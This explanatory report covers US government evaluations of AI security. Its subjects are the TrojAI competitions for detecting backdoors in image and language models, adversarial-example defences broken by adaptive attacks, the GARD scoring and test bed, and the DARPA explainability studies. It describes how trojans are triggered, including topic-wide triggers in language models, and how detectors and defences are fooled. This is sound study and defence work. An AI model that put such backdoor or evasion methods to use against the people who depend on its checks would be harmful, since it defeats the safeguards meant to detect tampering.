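4. NIST ran the detector on the test set in a virtual machine with no network connection. The detector examined one model at a time and gave a probability that the model contained a trojan.
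5. NIST published the score on a leaderboard. The team could submit again after roughly 12 hours.
6. NIST ran successful detectors on the holdout set, to check whether the teams had fitted them to the test set through repeated attempts.

This is the strict form of sequestration. NIST's *Submission* explains that the server suppressed each detector's logs so that nobody could use them to leak information about the secret models. If NIST had sent the test models to the teams, people could have searched for the trojans by hand, but IARPA wanted a detector that worked on its own. Research software often fails when its author isn't there to fix it, so NIST provided a separate server where teams could test their software on a few public models. NIST counted any missing answer as a probability of 0.5.

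Most of the successful detectors used one of two methods. In weight analysis, the detector calculates statistics from the model's weights (its internal numbers) and looks for patterns that distinguish trojaned models from clean ones. This is fast, but it works best on small models and needs other models for comparison. In trigger inversion, the detector searches for a small change to the input that consistently makes the model give the same wrong answer. If one small patch turns almost any stop sign into a speed limit sign, for example, the model may well contain a trojan. Trigger inversion takes far more computing, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the more successful method in the competitive rounds, especially as models grew.

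### The rounds of 2020

The June 2020 round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. Each model sorted pictures of invented traffic signs, set against real road scenes, into five classes with over 99% accuracy. The trigger was a single-colour polygon somewhere on the sign.

The testers wanted to learn what makes a trojan hard to find, so they varied the type of network, the size of the trigger and the share of training images that contained it. According to NIST's *image-classification-jun2020*, none of the three predicted how well detectors performed. The testers could therefore use the round to rank detectors, but they learned little about why detectors missed some trojans.

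NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes wrong answers more heavily the more confident they are, so lower scores are better. A detector that answered 0.5 for every model would score 0.693, and the pass mark was half that, 0.3465. *Cassandra* (2020) reports that the detector it introduced led the leaderboard for Round 0, an earlier trial, on 10 June with a score of 0.16.

On 3 August, NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020) announced the holdout results for five detectors that had passed on the test set:

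| Team | Cross-entropy | 95% margin of error | ROC-AUC (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IceTorch, 24 July | 0.225 | ±0.098 | 0.971 |
| IceTorch, 27 July | 0.233 | ±0.083 | 0.969 |
| Perspecta | 0.281 | ±0.117 | 0.920 |
| trojaicy | 0.399 | ±0.123 | 0.895 |
| Cassandra-XF | 0.414 | ±0.127 | 0.895 |

Two of the five detectors missed the pass mark on the holdout set. NIST concluded that the teams had not collectively overfitted to the test set, since several had passed again. That conclusion is fair, but 100 models are too few to show much about individual detectors. Only IceTorch's two detectors passed by more than the margin of error, and the two that failed may have done so by chance.

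NIST made each later round harder and used more models. The August round had 1,104 training models and 144 models in each secret set, while the third round had 1,008 training models and 288 in each secret set. Taylor Kulp-McDowall, who worked on the programme for IARPA, announced that the third round would vary how the testers had hardened the models against adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err. TrojAI's *Round4 Is Now Live* (2020) described subtler triggers for the fourth round, which opened on 17 December. A model could now have several triggers, and some worked only under certain conditions.

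### How the metric went wrong

Cross-entropy depends on the probability that the detector gave to the correct answer. If a detector rates a model as trojaned with probability *p*, the cost is:

−ln(*p*) if the model is trojaned

−ln(1 − *p*) if the model is clean

The detector's score is the average cost over all the models. These are the costs of different ratings for a clean model:

| Detector's rating of a clean model | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | Cost |
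|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Clean (correct) | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | Trojaned (wrong) | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | Trojaned (wrong) | 2.3 |
| 0.999 | Trojaned (wrong) | 6.9 |

A buyer who rejects every model rated above 0.5 would make the same mistake in each of the last three rows. But the penalty is three times as large at 0.999 as at 0.9, and it is infinite at a rating of exactly 1.

Teams soon learned to clip their probabilities, which means replacing extreme values with more moderate ones. Suppose a detector is right about 94 of 100 models and always gives its verdict a probability of 0.999. Its six mistakes raise its score to 0.415, so it fails. If the team clips every probability to between 0.05 and 0.95, the score falls to 0.228 and the detector passes easily, although it makes the same six mistakes.

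Clipping could be a legitimate correction. A detector that is wrong 6% of the time shouldn't report 99.9% confidence, and cross-entropy rewards a team for fixing that. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) notes that the metric measures both accuracy and calibration, which is how well a detector's probabilities match how often it is right. But IARPA mainly wanted to know whether detectors could tell trojaned models from clean ones, and Reese and colleagues report that teams spent significant time on calibration instead. The June results show how much calibration could matter. Perspecta passed and trojaicy failed, although they were almost equally good at separating the two kinds of model, with ROC-AUCs of 0.920 and 0.895.

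ROC-AUC, which the programme later adopted as its main metric, stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. To draw the curve, a tester moves the threshold from 0 to 1 and plots the share of trojaned models the detector catches against the share of clean models it wrongly flags. The area under the curve equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, which is 0.5 for a detector that guesses.

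For example, suppose a detector rates three clean models 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and three trojaned models 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. There are nine ways to pair a trojaned model with a clean one, and the trojaned model has the higher rating in eight of them, so the ROC-AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. Only the order of the ratings matters, so halving all six would not change the ROC-AUC.

That solves the overconfidence problem but creates another for buyers, who need a threshold. A detector that rates every clean model 0.001 and every trojaned model 0.002 has a perfect ROC-AUC, but a buyer who uses a threshold of 0.5 would accept every model, including the trojaned ones.

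Neither metric measures how well a detector would perform where trojans are rare. Suppose a detector catches 90% of trojaned models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones. In a TrojAI round, where half the models are trojaned, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only one in 1,000 models on the market is trojaned, the detector raises about 110 false alarms for every trojan it finds. The true share may be even lower. Reese and colleagues write that nobody is currently seeing hidden triggers in the wild, and that scans of public model collections with TrojAI methods have found no coordinated attacks.

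### What counts as a trojan?

Some of the labels were wrong, even though the testers had planted the trojans themselves. NIST told participants that a software bug had left at least four models in the June round labeled "poisoned" when they had no trigger. Two of them were among the 100 test models. A detector that correctly gave both a 0.001 probability of being poisoned would have added 0.138 to its error score, or 40% of the pass mark.

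A deeper problem was that a clean model can behave like a trojaned one. If a model keeps mistaking one kind of sign for another, the cause may be a trojan or just poor training. The effects of adversarial examples are also hard to tell from those of trojans, because a carefully designed patch can fool a model that nobody has tampered with. Reese and colleagues call false positives a major issue throughout the programme. To reduce them, the testers used only accurate models and hardened those models against adversarial examples. This made the models easier to label but less like those a buyer might be offered.

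Some clean models have weaknesses that closely resemble trojans, which researchers call natural trojans. They arise when a model learns a misleading shortcut from its training data. Reese and colleagues imagine a model that identifies buildings in aerial photographs and has learned that schools have football pitches. An enemy who discovered this could build a pitch on a military base so that the model would mistake it for a school, without tampering with the model itself.

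Natural trojans appear to be common. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of the 552 clean training models in the August 2020 round had natural backdoors that were hard to distinguish from planted ones. For instance, a small change to a picture may be enough to make a model confuse two similar species of bird, and trigger inversion will find that change. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) also reports such weaknesses in downloaded models and compares them to vulnerabilities in ordinary software.

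Researchers at Johns Hopkins used a different definition, looking for clean test models that at least half of the teams' best detectors had misclassified. In nine of the first twelve rounds, these made up 4% to 14% of the clean models, but in the August 2020 round only two of 72 met the definition. This doesn't contradict *EX-RAY*, since a model may have a weakness that the best detectors have learned to ignore. The misclassified models also tended to be the ones testers had hardened most against adversarial examples, though not in every round. The hardening, which was meant to make the labels clearer, may therefore have made some clean models harder to judge.

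The Johns Hopkins researchers then tested whether natural trojans were as powerful as planted ones. They took the traffic sign models from a 2022 round and designed patches to fool them. On clean models, no patch of the same form as the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, while the planted triggers worked almost always. The researchers concluded that the two were different kinds of weakness and that natural trojans had not distorted the programme's scores. The evidence for the second conclusion is thin, because only one of the 108 clean models in this round had confused most detectors, compared with up to 14% in other rounds.

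Whether a natural trojan should count as a false positive depends on what the buyer wants to know. A buyer who suspects the supplier of sabotage needs to know whether somebody planted the weakness. A buyer who only wants to know whether an attacker could exploit the model should care about both planted and natural trojans, so some detections scored as false positives on the leaderboard were useful warnings for that buyer.

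### Overfitting and weak transfer

NIST later ran many of the fourth round's detectors on the training set and on both secret sets, test and holdout. The detectors often did better on the training set than on the secret sets, a sign of overfitting. One team, Perspecta-PurdueRutgers, submitted three detectors in a row that did very well on the training models and poorly on the others. Its next detector did worse in training but better on the secret models, and passed. NIST found no detectors that did much better on the test set than on the holdout set, so the teams had apparently not learned the test set through repeated attempts.

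But a detector that does well on secret models from one round may still fail on those from another. NIST also tested detectors from the second, third and fourth rounds on models from the other two. All three rounds involved image classification, yet a detector from the ARM-UCSD team that did well in the third round did poorly on models from the second and fourth. Perspecta-PurdueRutgers made more progress, and some of its later detectors also worked fairly well on models from earlier rounds.

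Moving to a different kind of AI was harder still, and each new field required significant work from the teams even when the basic method stayed the same. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists rounds up to December 2024 that covered language, object detection, malware detection and game-like navigation tasks. The testers tried to encourage more general detectors by releasing fewer training models, with only one clean and one trojaned model in some rounds.

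NIST warned in *Results* that the leaderboard scores apply only to the dataset in question and "do not indicate general purpose trojan detection algorithm quality". A high TrojAI score is therefore not proof that a vendor's scanner finds trojans in general.

Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining those from any single team. For the third round, NIST trained a program to weigh the ratings of 17 detectors from three teams. The combination had a cross-entropy of 0.148 on holdout models, compared with about 0.23 for the best single-team combination. Reese and colleagues take this as evidence that it was worth paying several teams to work on the same problem.

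### Large language models

The series expanded to language models after Meta released the weights of its LLaMA models in 2023. Language models were expensive to produce, so the April 2024 round had only 12 training models and 12 test models. Four teams got a perfect ROC-AUC of 1 on the test set, and someone who saw only the leaderboard might have thought they had solved the problem.

To qualify for that round, every planted trigger had to work more than 95% of the time. An attacker may not need such a reliable trigger if many people use the model. Researchers at the Software Engineering Institute therefore tried the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models that NIST had left out, whose triggers worked less often. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. In a similar experiment with smaller models that answer questions about a text, the typical detector lost less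 than 0.05 of its ROC-AUC. The samples are small, but they show that a perfect score could depend on how the testers chose the models.

In their final report, Reese and colleagues call large language models a "security crisis" and say that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of new attacks make traditional detection methods obsolete. Trigger inversion works well on images because a detector can adjust a patch gradually and measure whether it is getting closer to a trigger. Words can't be adjusted gradually, and there are too many combinations to try them all. Researchers have also built trojans that respond to a whole topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular phrase.

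This reasoning is persuasive, but TrojAI's own tests support it only in part. They covered few language models, none with more than 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so they provide no direct evidence about the largest systems. Encouragingly, simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity could detect trojan behaviour effectively, although their success depended on how the testers had inserted the trojan.

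A buyer who finds a trojan in a model too valuable to throw away needs a way to remove it. In 2024 the programme added rounds on removing trojans, with a metric called fidelity. It multiplies the share of the trigger's success rate that the repair eliminates by the share of the model's accuracy that survives. If a repair cuts the trigger's success rate from 100% to 40% and the model's accuracy from 90% to 81%, the fidelity is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. SRI reported a fidelity of 0.97 for one of its methods on image models. On language models, the best score in a snapshot of the leaderboard was 0.52, slightly above the 0.45 of the sample program that NIST gave teams as a template.

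Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet be certain that a trojan has been completely removed. They recommend that organisations test models before using them in critical systems, check where the models and their training data came from, and watch for unusual behaviour once the models are in use.

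## Robustness to adversarial inputs: NIST's terminology and DARPA's test bed

An attacker can make a model fail without planting a trojan, by altering its input. When DARPA (2019) announced its programme on this problem, it gave the example of a stop sign with a few visual alterations. A person could easily read the sign, but a self-driving car's model mistook it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. The altered sign is an adversarial example, and a model is robust to the extent that such changes don't affect its answers.

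### The worst case

Ordinary accuracy is an average over typical inputs, but attackers look for the inputs on which a model does worst. A definition of robustness therefore needs a limit on how much they may change an input. For photographs, researchers often let the attacker brighten or darken each pixel by up to 8 of its 256 levels, so the picture still looks the same to a person.

Let *f* be the model, *x* a test image, *y* its correct label, δ a change to the image and ε the limit on the size of that change. (This ε is unrelated to the one in differential privacy.) Then:

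robust accuracy = share of test images for which *f*(*x* + δ) = *y* for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Robustness is hard to test because the model must withstand every allowed change to an input. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and if each can move up to 8 levels in either direction, the number of possible changes has about 3,780 digits. Nobody can try them all, so testers run an attack, a program that searches for a harmful change. If the attack finds one, the model isn't robust on that image, but a failed search can mean either that the model is robust there or that the search was poor.

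Here are invented results for one model on 100 images:

| Test | Images classified correctly |
|---|---|
| No attack | 95 |
| Attack A | 60 |
| Attack B | 45 |
| Both attacks, counting an image only if neither works | 40 |
| Every permitted change | Unknown, at most 40 |

A third attack might lower the score to 10 or 0, but no further attack can raise it, so testing with attacks gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

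NIST could make its face recognition results more precise by adding photographs, but a robustness test that used a weak attack on 10,000 images would give a precise estimate of the wrong quantity. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) notes that it is hard to tell whether a defence has made a model more robust or has only made harmful changes to its inputs harder to find.

### Defences that failed when the tests changed

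Most attacks rely on the model's gradient, which shows how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's error. A defence can scramble the gradient, for instance by adding random noise or an extra processing step. The usual attack then can't use the gradient to find the harmful changes, although they still exist.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that this was common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, whose inventors claimed they worked even against an attacker with full access to the model. Seven of the nine relied on scrambled gradients. Athalye and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of the seven and stayed within the limits its inventors had set. They defeated six completely, reducing accuracy under attack to 9% or less, and one partly, reducing it to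 55%.

The two other defences used adversarial training, which means generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to classify them correctly. The better of the two still classified 47% of images correctly under attack, though this is an upper bound because a stronger attack could lower it. The images were small photographs, and an ordinary model classifies 95% of them correctly when they are unaltered.

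Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a test has gone wrong. One is that an attack sometimes fails even with no limit on how much it can change the input. Such an attack should always succeed, because it could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so any failure means the attack is faulty. Another sign is that an attacker who knows nothing about the model succeeds more often than one who knows everything about it.

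Researchers then began to treat the list as a test that a defence could pass. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) objected that a defence can show none of the five signs and still depend on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues had themselves warned that the signs might not cover every case.

The main advice in the testing guidelines of these years was to use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs against the specific defence. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) reported in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that almost no new defences had faced an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third had in 2018, and nearly all had by 2020. They credited the guidelines with a real improvement, then tested whether it was enough by attacking 13 defences from leading conferences, almost all of which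 had already been evaluated with adaptive attacks. They substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

Tramèr and colleagues used simpler attacks than the defences' inventors had, and needed no new techniques. Many inventors had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without considering how to adapt it to their own. No single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences, so Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive testing cannot be automated. They advised testers to start with simple attacks, to target the whole defence, and to check that what the attack optimises corresponds to fooling the model.

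Tramèr and colleagues chose their 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the failure of all 13 doesn't give a failure rate for defences in general. They also didn't claim that the ideas were worthless. But one successful attack within the agreed limits is enough to refute a claim of robustness, so the evidence doesn't depend on a large sample. To establish such a claim, the defender has to show that no attack within those limits can succeed.

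### NIST's draft of 2019

NIST took up the subject between those two studies and began with words. Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019), in *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (draft NISTIR 8269), reviewed more than a dozen surveys of the field and combined their categories into one scheme. The draft, which NIST wrote with the non-profit MITRE, appeared on 30 October 2019. It has three dimensions, with attacks divided further by target, technique and knowledge:

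| Dimension | Main categories |
|---|---|
| Attacks: target | Physical objects and sensors; digital data; the model itself |
| Attacks: technique | During training: obtaining the training data or poisoning it. During use: evasion (adversarial examples) or "oracle" attacks, which question the model to learn about it or its data |
| Attacks: knowledge | Black box (only inputs and outputs); gray box (partial); white box (complete) |
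| Defences | Against attacks during training; against attacks during use |
| Consequences | Loss of integrity (wrong answers), availability (an unusable system) or confidentiality, including privacy |

Earlier surveys had treated consequences as part of the attacker's intent. Tabassi and colleagues separated the two because consequences also depend on the defence and may not be what the attacker wanted.

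NIST's draft did not try to quantify risk, which NIST expected to depend heavily on where an organisation used the model. It aimed first to establish a common language that could inform later standards for assessing security. This order makes sense, because a robustness score means little without a description of the attack. Two vendors might each report 60% accuracy under attack, but one may have assumed a black-box attacker and the other a white-box attacker, or one may have tested faint changes to pixels and the other stickers on a real sign. The draft gave vendors terms for describing these differences, but no method for determining whose model was more robust.

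Having a category in the draft also doesn't mean that a defence works. The list of defences includes feature squeezing, which smooths an image to remove an attacker's changes, but *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) had already reported attacks that defeated it, both alone and in combination with other methods. The list also includes gradient masking, the broader category that includes the scrambled gradients of 2018. Tabassi and colleagues did warn that an attacker could get round several of the listed methods by training a substitute model and attacking that.

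NIST took comments on the draft until 30 January 2020 but never finished it. In March 2023, NIST withdrew it and replaced it with a new draft.

### DARPA's GARD programme

DARPA wanted better defences as well as better terminology. Its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), described an arms race that attackers were winning and a field that was growing pessimistic. The programme aimed to produce a theory of why models are vulnerable, defences that work against broad classes of attack, and a way of testing those defences in realistic scenarios. DARPA excluded research on defences that work against only one specific attack. It planned four years of work in three phases, moving from single cameras or microphones to combinations of sensors.

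No organisation could both develop defences and build the test bed, and a separate government evaluator designed the scenarios. Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research produced the testing tools, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

#### How GARD scored a defence

The scores combine four measurements of accuracy. Here they are with invented values:

| Symbol | Model | Accuracy |
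|---|---|---|
| *N* | Not attacked, no defence | 90% |
| *P* | Attacked, no defence | 10% |
| *B* | Attacked, with an existing baseline defence | 30% |
| *M* | Attacked, with the new defence | 50% |

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence restores:

DFOM = (*M* − *P*) ÷ (*N* − *P*) = 40 ÷ 80 = 0.5

The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that gain with the gain from the baseline:

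DIBD = (*M* − *P*) ÷ (*B* − *P*) = 40 ÷ 20 = 2

For images, DARPA wanted a DFOM above 0.3 in the first phase, 0.7 in the second and 0.95 in the third. In the example, 0.95 would mean 86% accuracy under attack, against 90% without one. That final target was very ambitious. By comparison, the 47% from the 2018 study would give a DFOM of about 0.5, if the same attack reduced an ordinary model's accuracy from 95% to zero.

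The DIBD target for sound and video in the last phase was above 100. A defence that restores all the lost accuracy can reach 100 only if the baseline restores no more than 1% of it, so meeting the target depended as much on a nearly useless baseline as on a good new defence.

The upper-bound problem also affects both scores. If a tester in the example adapts the attack to the new defence and *M* falls from 50% to 15%, the DFOM drops to 0.06 and the DIBD to 0.25. DARPA warned that a weak attack could distort a simpler measure, *N* − *M*. The two main scores partly correct for an attack that is weak against every model, but they can't correct for one that is weak only against the new defence.

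DARPA limited the programme to published attacks and ruled out developing new ones. This restriction may be less serious for a test of security than it looks, because Tramèr and colleagues had defeated 13 defences using only well-known tools. Their results suggest that the evaluators' skill in adapting old attacks mattered more than the supply of new ones.

#### Armory and its datasets

The test bed, Armory, runs a model in a software container. All attacks and defences follow the same format, so the tester can swap them freely. According to Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, a catalogue entry that reproduces the project's documentation, a single configuration file specifies each evaluation so that other laboratories can repeat it. In Armory's *Scenarios*, each test specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The scenarios cover ordinary photographs, satellite images, video, speech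 recognition, speaker identification and poisoned training data.

The evaluators made their tests more adaptive with successive datasets. APRICOT contains more than 1,000 photographs of real places with a printed adversarial patch, a pattern designed to make a detector see an object that isn't there. These are real physical attacks, but the printed patches can't be redesigned to counter later defences. Its successor, DAPRICOT, has blank green screens in place of the patches, along with lighting data, so a tester can design a new patch for each defence and digitally insert it as if it had been in the original scene. Later datasets used the same method in CARLA, a driving simulator.

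DARPA (2021) released Armory, APRICOT and other testing tools to the public in December 2021. NIST kept its face photographs and trojaned models secret, but Bruce Draper, who was by then running GARD, wanted testing to be as open as it is in cryptography, where anyone may try to break a system. Secrecy matters less in an adaptive test, because the tester designs the attack after the defence is finished, but the test does require someone who can design such attacks. Draper said trust often comes from knowing that a system has been "tested by a skilled evaluator with the right tools and data". To train evaluators, Google supplied "test dummies", defences it knew were broken, for researchers to practise on.

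#### What the evaluations found

Armory's developers published reference scores for ordinary models and simple defences. These come from Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations*, for a detector that looks for objects in simulated overhead views. The scores are mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well a detector finds and labels objects. The last column applies DARPA's formula to them:

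| Sensors and attack | No attack | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, baseline defence | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour camera, weaker attack | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
| Colour camera, stronger attack | 0.65 | 0.05 | Not measured | – |
| Colour and depth, weaker attack | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Colour and depth, stronger attack | 0.66 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |

On the colour camera, the undefended detector kept two-thirds of its performance under the weaker attack. Under the stronger attack it lost almost all of it and reported 56 nonexistent objects per image, up from three, so testing with only the weaker attack would have overstated its robustness. The baseline defence for the colour camera, image compression, lowered the score even under the weaker attack. Armory's developers have no result for compression under the stronger attack because their implementation blocked the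 gradient that the attack needs. Athalye and colleagues had shown how to get round this obstacle.

Each row is based on only 20 images, so the small differences mean little. The scores also don't cover the defences that GARD's own teams developed. DARPA's programme page lists tools but no results against the targets. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge, said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and had passed some of its tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. "State of the art" compares them with other defences in the field, which were weak. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending.

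The simulated tests also left out some physical effects. DARPA had planned at least one physical scenario per phase, but *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that the patches in the CARLA part of GARD's seventh evaluation were only pasted into finished images. Its experiments placed the patches inside the simulated scene, where the simulator's lighting and perspective affect them.

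Defences against adversarial patches still transferred poorly to new datasets after GARD. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) tested two recent defences, PAD and NAPGuard, on five datasets. Both did well on the dataset they had been trained on. On higher-resolution street scenes, PAD often missed the patch or blacked out a building behind a pedestrian instead, and one measure of NAPGuard's ability to locate patches fell by 80%. TrojAI's detectors also transferred poorly to models from other rounds.

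In March 2025, DARPA introduced another programme, SABER, which sends teams to attack military AI systems in the settings where soldiers would use them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) explains that most demonstrations of attacks had taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can access the model's inner workings. In *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the programme's manager, Nathaniel Bastian, told prospective contractors that the operational security risks of battlefield AI were "unknown". GARD had deliberately excluded military systems, so this isn't evidence that it failed, but commanders could not use its scores to judge how likely an attack was to succeed in the field.

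### Certified robustness

Unlike an attack, a proof can establish that a model's answer will not change when its input is altered within a stated limit. This is called certified robustness.

One simple proof works as follows. Suppose the model gives each label a score, and a mathematician has shown that a change of size *r* to the image can move any score by at most *L* × *r*. If the top label leads the next one by *g*, the leader can fall by at most *L* × *r* while its rival rises by the same amount. The answer therefore can't change as long as

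*r* < *g* ÷ (2*L*)

If "stop sign" scores 2 points higher than "speed limit" and *L* is 4, no change to the input smaller than 0.25 can alter the answer, regardless of the attacker's method or computing power.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and provably continues to classify correctly under every change up to ε. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy. If the invented model from the start of this section had a certified accuracy of 25%, its robust accuracy would be between 25% and 40%. Further attacks could lower the top of that range, and better proofs could raise the bottom. In their 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues left out two defences that came with proofs.

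However, the guarantee holds only for the kind and size of change covered by the proof. A certificate for faint changes to every pixel doesn't cover a bright sticker on one corner of a sign, and GARD's evaluators set no limit on how much a patch could alter the pixels it covered. Adversarial training, which offers no proof, has a similar weakness, because training against one kind of change gives only limited protection against others. Certificates also become harder to obtain as networks grow. A certificate shows only that an answer is stable. A model that labels every image a stop sign would be perfectly stable, which is why certified accuracy counts only correct answers.

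### NIST's report of 2025

NIST AI 100-2 succeeded the 2019 draft. Its current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, March 2025), extends the scheme to large language models and chatbots. It classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and describes ways to mitigate them. Its purpose has hardly changed since 2019. It offers a common language meant to inform other standards and future practice guides.

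NIST found an error in the report in June 2025 and left the correction for a future revision. In May 2026, the OECD's database of AI policies still listed the 2025 edition in its entry *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026).

Robustness is harder to define and measure for chatbots than for image classifiers. Each picture given to an image classifier has a correct label, and a tester can limit the attacker to changes that a person wouldn't notice. A chatbot's user may type anything, so there is no natural limit (ε) on the size of a change, and many questions have no single correct answer. Testers have to agree on which responses the chatbot should never give before they can count an attack as a success.

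## Explainability: DARPA's user studies and NIST's four principles

Explanations, like a chatbot's replies, rarely have a single correct version to score them against. Suppose a spam filter sends a job offer to the junk folder, with the explanation that the message came from an unknown sender and mentioned money. The tester knows the filter made a mistake because the message is labeled as legitimate, but has no label to check the explanation against.

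Testers can judge an explanation in two ways. They can measure its effect on people, for instance by checking whether readers get better at guessing which messages the filter will junk. They can also measure its fidelity, meaning how well it matches what the filter did. If the stated reason is a mention of money, but deleting it doesn't change the filter's score, that reason was false. An explanation can do well on one measure and badly on the other. A printout of the filter's 100,000 internal numbers would be perfectly faithful but useless to the person who missed the job offer, while an invented reason might satisfy that person completely.

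DARPA concentrated on how explanations affect people and funded four years of experiments. NIST tried to define what a good explanation needs, including fidelity to how the system produced its output.

### DARPA's programme

DARPA formulated its Explainable Artificial Intelligence programme, XAI, in 2015, according to the retrospective *DARPA’s Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021). *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) outlined the call for proposals to prospective contractors on 11 August 2016. Work began in May 2017 and ended in 2021.

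*DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes two technical areas. In the first, eleven teams built models that are easier to explain and interfaces for presenting the explanations. In the second, a single team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition studied the psychology of explanation and worked out what to measure. The Naval Research Laboratory was the independent evaluator.

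DARPA also chose two problem areas. In data analysis, a system searches large collections of images, video and text and makes recommendations to an intelligence analyst, who has to decide which ones to pursue. In autonomy, an operator decides which missions to give to a drone or another self-directed system. The analyst and the operator both need to know when the system is likely to be wrong.

The programme began by assuming a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. A decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions, is easy to follow but often less accurate than a deep neural network. Gunning and Aha illustrated this trade-off with a graph they called "notional", so it showed DARPA's expectations rather than measured results.

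The teams tried three strategies to improve both. Some altered neural networks so that their internal parts matched things people recognise, such as wheels or handlebars. Some used models whose structure a person can read. Others treated a finished model as a black box, fed it many inputs and fitted a simpler model to its outputs.

The evaluation plan had four conditions. Users would work with an explainable system that gave all of its explanations, some of them, or none, or with a leading conventional system. Comparing the first three conditions would show what the explanations contributed, and comparing them with the fourth would show whether the explainable system was less accurate. But in the first phase the teams picked their own test problems, from Atari games to news articles, so DARPA could not rank the teams on a shared task as NIST ranked search engines and trojan detectors.

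### How to measure the effect on people

Gunning and Aha list these categories of measure, of which correctability was "extra credit":

| Category | What the tester wants to know | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Do people find the explanation clear and useful? | Ratings on a questionnaire |
| Mental model | Do people understand how the system works? | Predictions of what it will do next |
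| Task performance | Do people do their own job better? | Correct decisions and time taken |
| Trust | Do people rely on the system when they should? | How often they follow good and bad advice |
| Correctability | Can people find and fix its errors? | Errors identified and corrected |

In *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018), Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues developed ways to measure most of these for the programme. On their satisfaction scale, users give a rating from 1 to 5 to each of eight statements, such as "This explanation lets me judge when I should trust and not trust" the system. Independent researchers can use a separate checklist to judge the explanation before any user sees it.

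The evidence for the satisfaction scale was thin. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting which statements belonged on it, and most did well. They then had eight volunteers rate good and bad explanations of everyday technology. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, a large gap, but with so few people it was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. They still concluded that the scale was valid.

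Even with a bigger sample, the scale would measure whether people feel they understand, which is a doubtful guide to whether they do. One of the deliberately bad explanations was that computers forecast a hurricane's path by looking up where earlier hurricanes from the same starting point had gone. This is wrong but easy to follow, and a reader who knows nothing about forecasting might rate it highly.

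To find out what people really understand about a system, a researcher has to draw out their mental model, the picture they have of how it works. Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen methods, including asking people to think aloud, draw a diagram, find errors in a faulty explanation or predict the system's next output. The researcher can then compare a user's account with an expert's. In their example, an expert's account of cruise control has six propositions, one of which is that the control unit calculates the car's speed. A user who mentions three of the six has a model that is 50% complete by this measure.

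These methods can give different results. Hoffman and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people who drew better diagrams of a system were no better at predicting its behavior, and in which people ran a simulated factory process well while misunderstanding how it worked. They therefore recommend using more than one method.

Trust needs a different kind of score, because more of it is not always better. Here are invented results for three analysts who each receive 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right:

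| Analyst | Good advice followed (of 80) | Bad advice followed (of 20) | Right decisions (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 80 |
| B | 76 | 6 | 90 |
| C | 50 | 2 | 68 |

Analyst A would probably report the most trust in the system on a questionnaire, but analyst B uses it best. Hoffman and colleagues call analyst B's kind of trust appropriate trust. They also advised researchers to measure trust repeatedly during an experiment, since one strange mistake can destroy it.

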